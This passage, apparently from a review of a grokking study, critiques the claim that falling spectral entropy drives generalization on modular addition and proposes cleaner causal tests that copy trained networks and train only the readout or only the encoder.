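That proposal concerns spectral entropy, which measures how evenly a network's features vary across directions. If $p_k$ is the share of the variance along direction $k$ of $d$, the normalized entropy is

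$$\tilde H=-\frac{1}{\ln d}\sum_{k=1}^{d}p_k\ln p_k .$$

The measure is 1 when the variance is spread evenly and 0 when the variance lies in a single direction. In ten runs on addition modulo 97, it fell from about 0.78 at the start to about 0.61 when the network generalized.

The team tried to prevent this drop in entropy by replacing each example's features during training with a mix of 90% its own and 10% another example's. The average time to generalize rose from 14,360 steps to 19,420. When they also forced the norm to follow its usual path, the average rose to 22,664 steps among the 28 of 30 networks that generalized. They conclude that the drop in entropy drives generalization more than the norm does.

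The mixing is a poor way to control entropy, though. If the other example is effectively random, mixing multiplies the variance in every direction by $0.9^2+0.1^2=0.82$. The shares $p_k$ stay the same, and so does the entropy. Mixing can therefore affect entropy only by changing what the network learns, and it also gives the readout features contaminated by examples with other answers. That alone could slow generalization. The fully connected network modulo 41 shows that a drop in entropy isn't sufficient either, since its entropy fell to 0.15. (The authors suspect that such networks are poorly suited to the periodic features the task needs, but other fully connected networks have grokked on modular arithmetic.)

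Controlling every other quantity may be impossible, because changing the norm of a simple network also changes its logits, gradients and effective learning rate. A more practical standard is to copy a network just after it has fitted its data, change one quantity in some of the copies, and then try to undo the effect through the proposed mechanism. The temperature experiment, which restored the logit scale at a raised norm, came close to meeting this standard.

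A similar test could be used for feature learning. One copy of the network would train only its readout and another only its encoder, with the same loss and learning rate. If the first copy generalized, the features were already good enough and the readout was causing the delay. If only the second did, the encoder was causing the delay, but the test would not show whether it was slowly improving one mechanism or replacing it with another.
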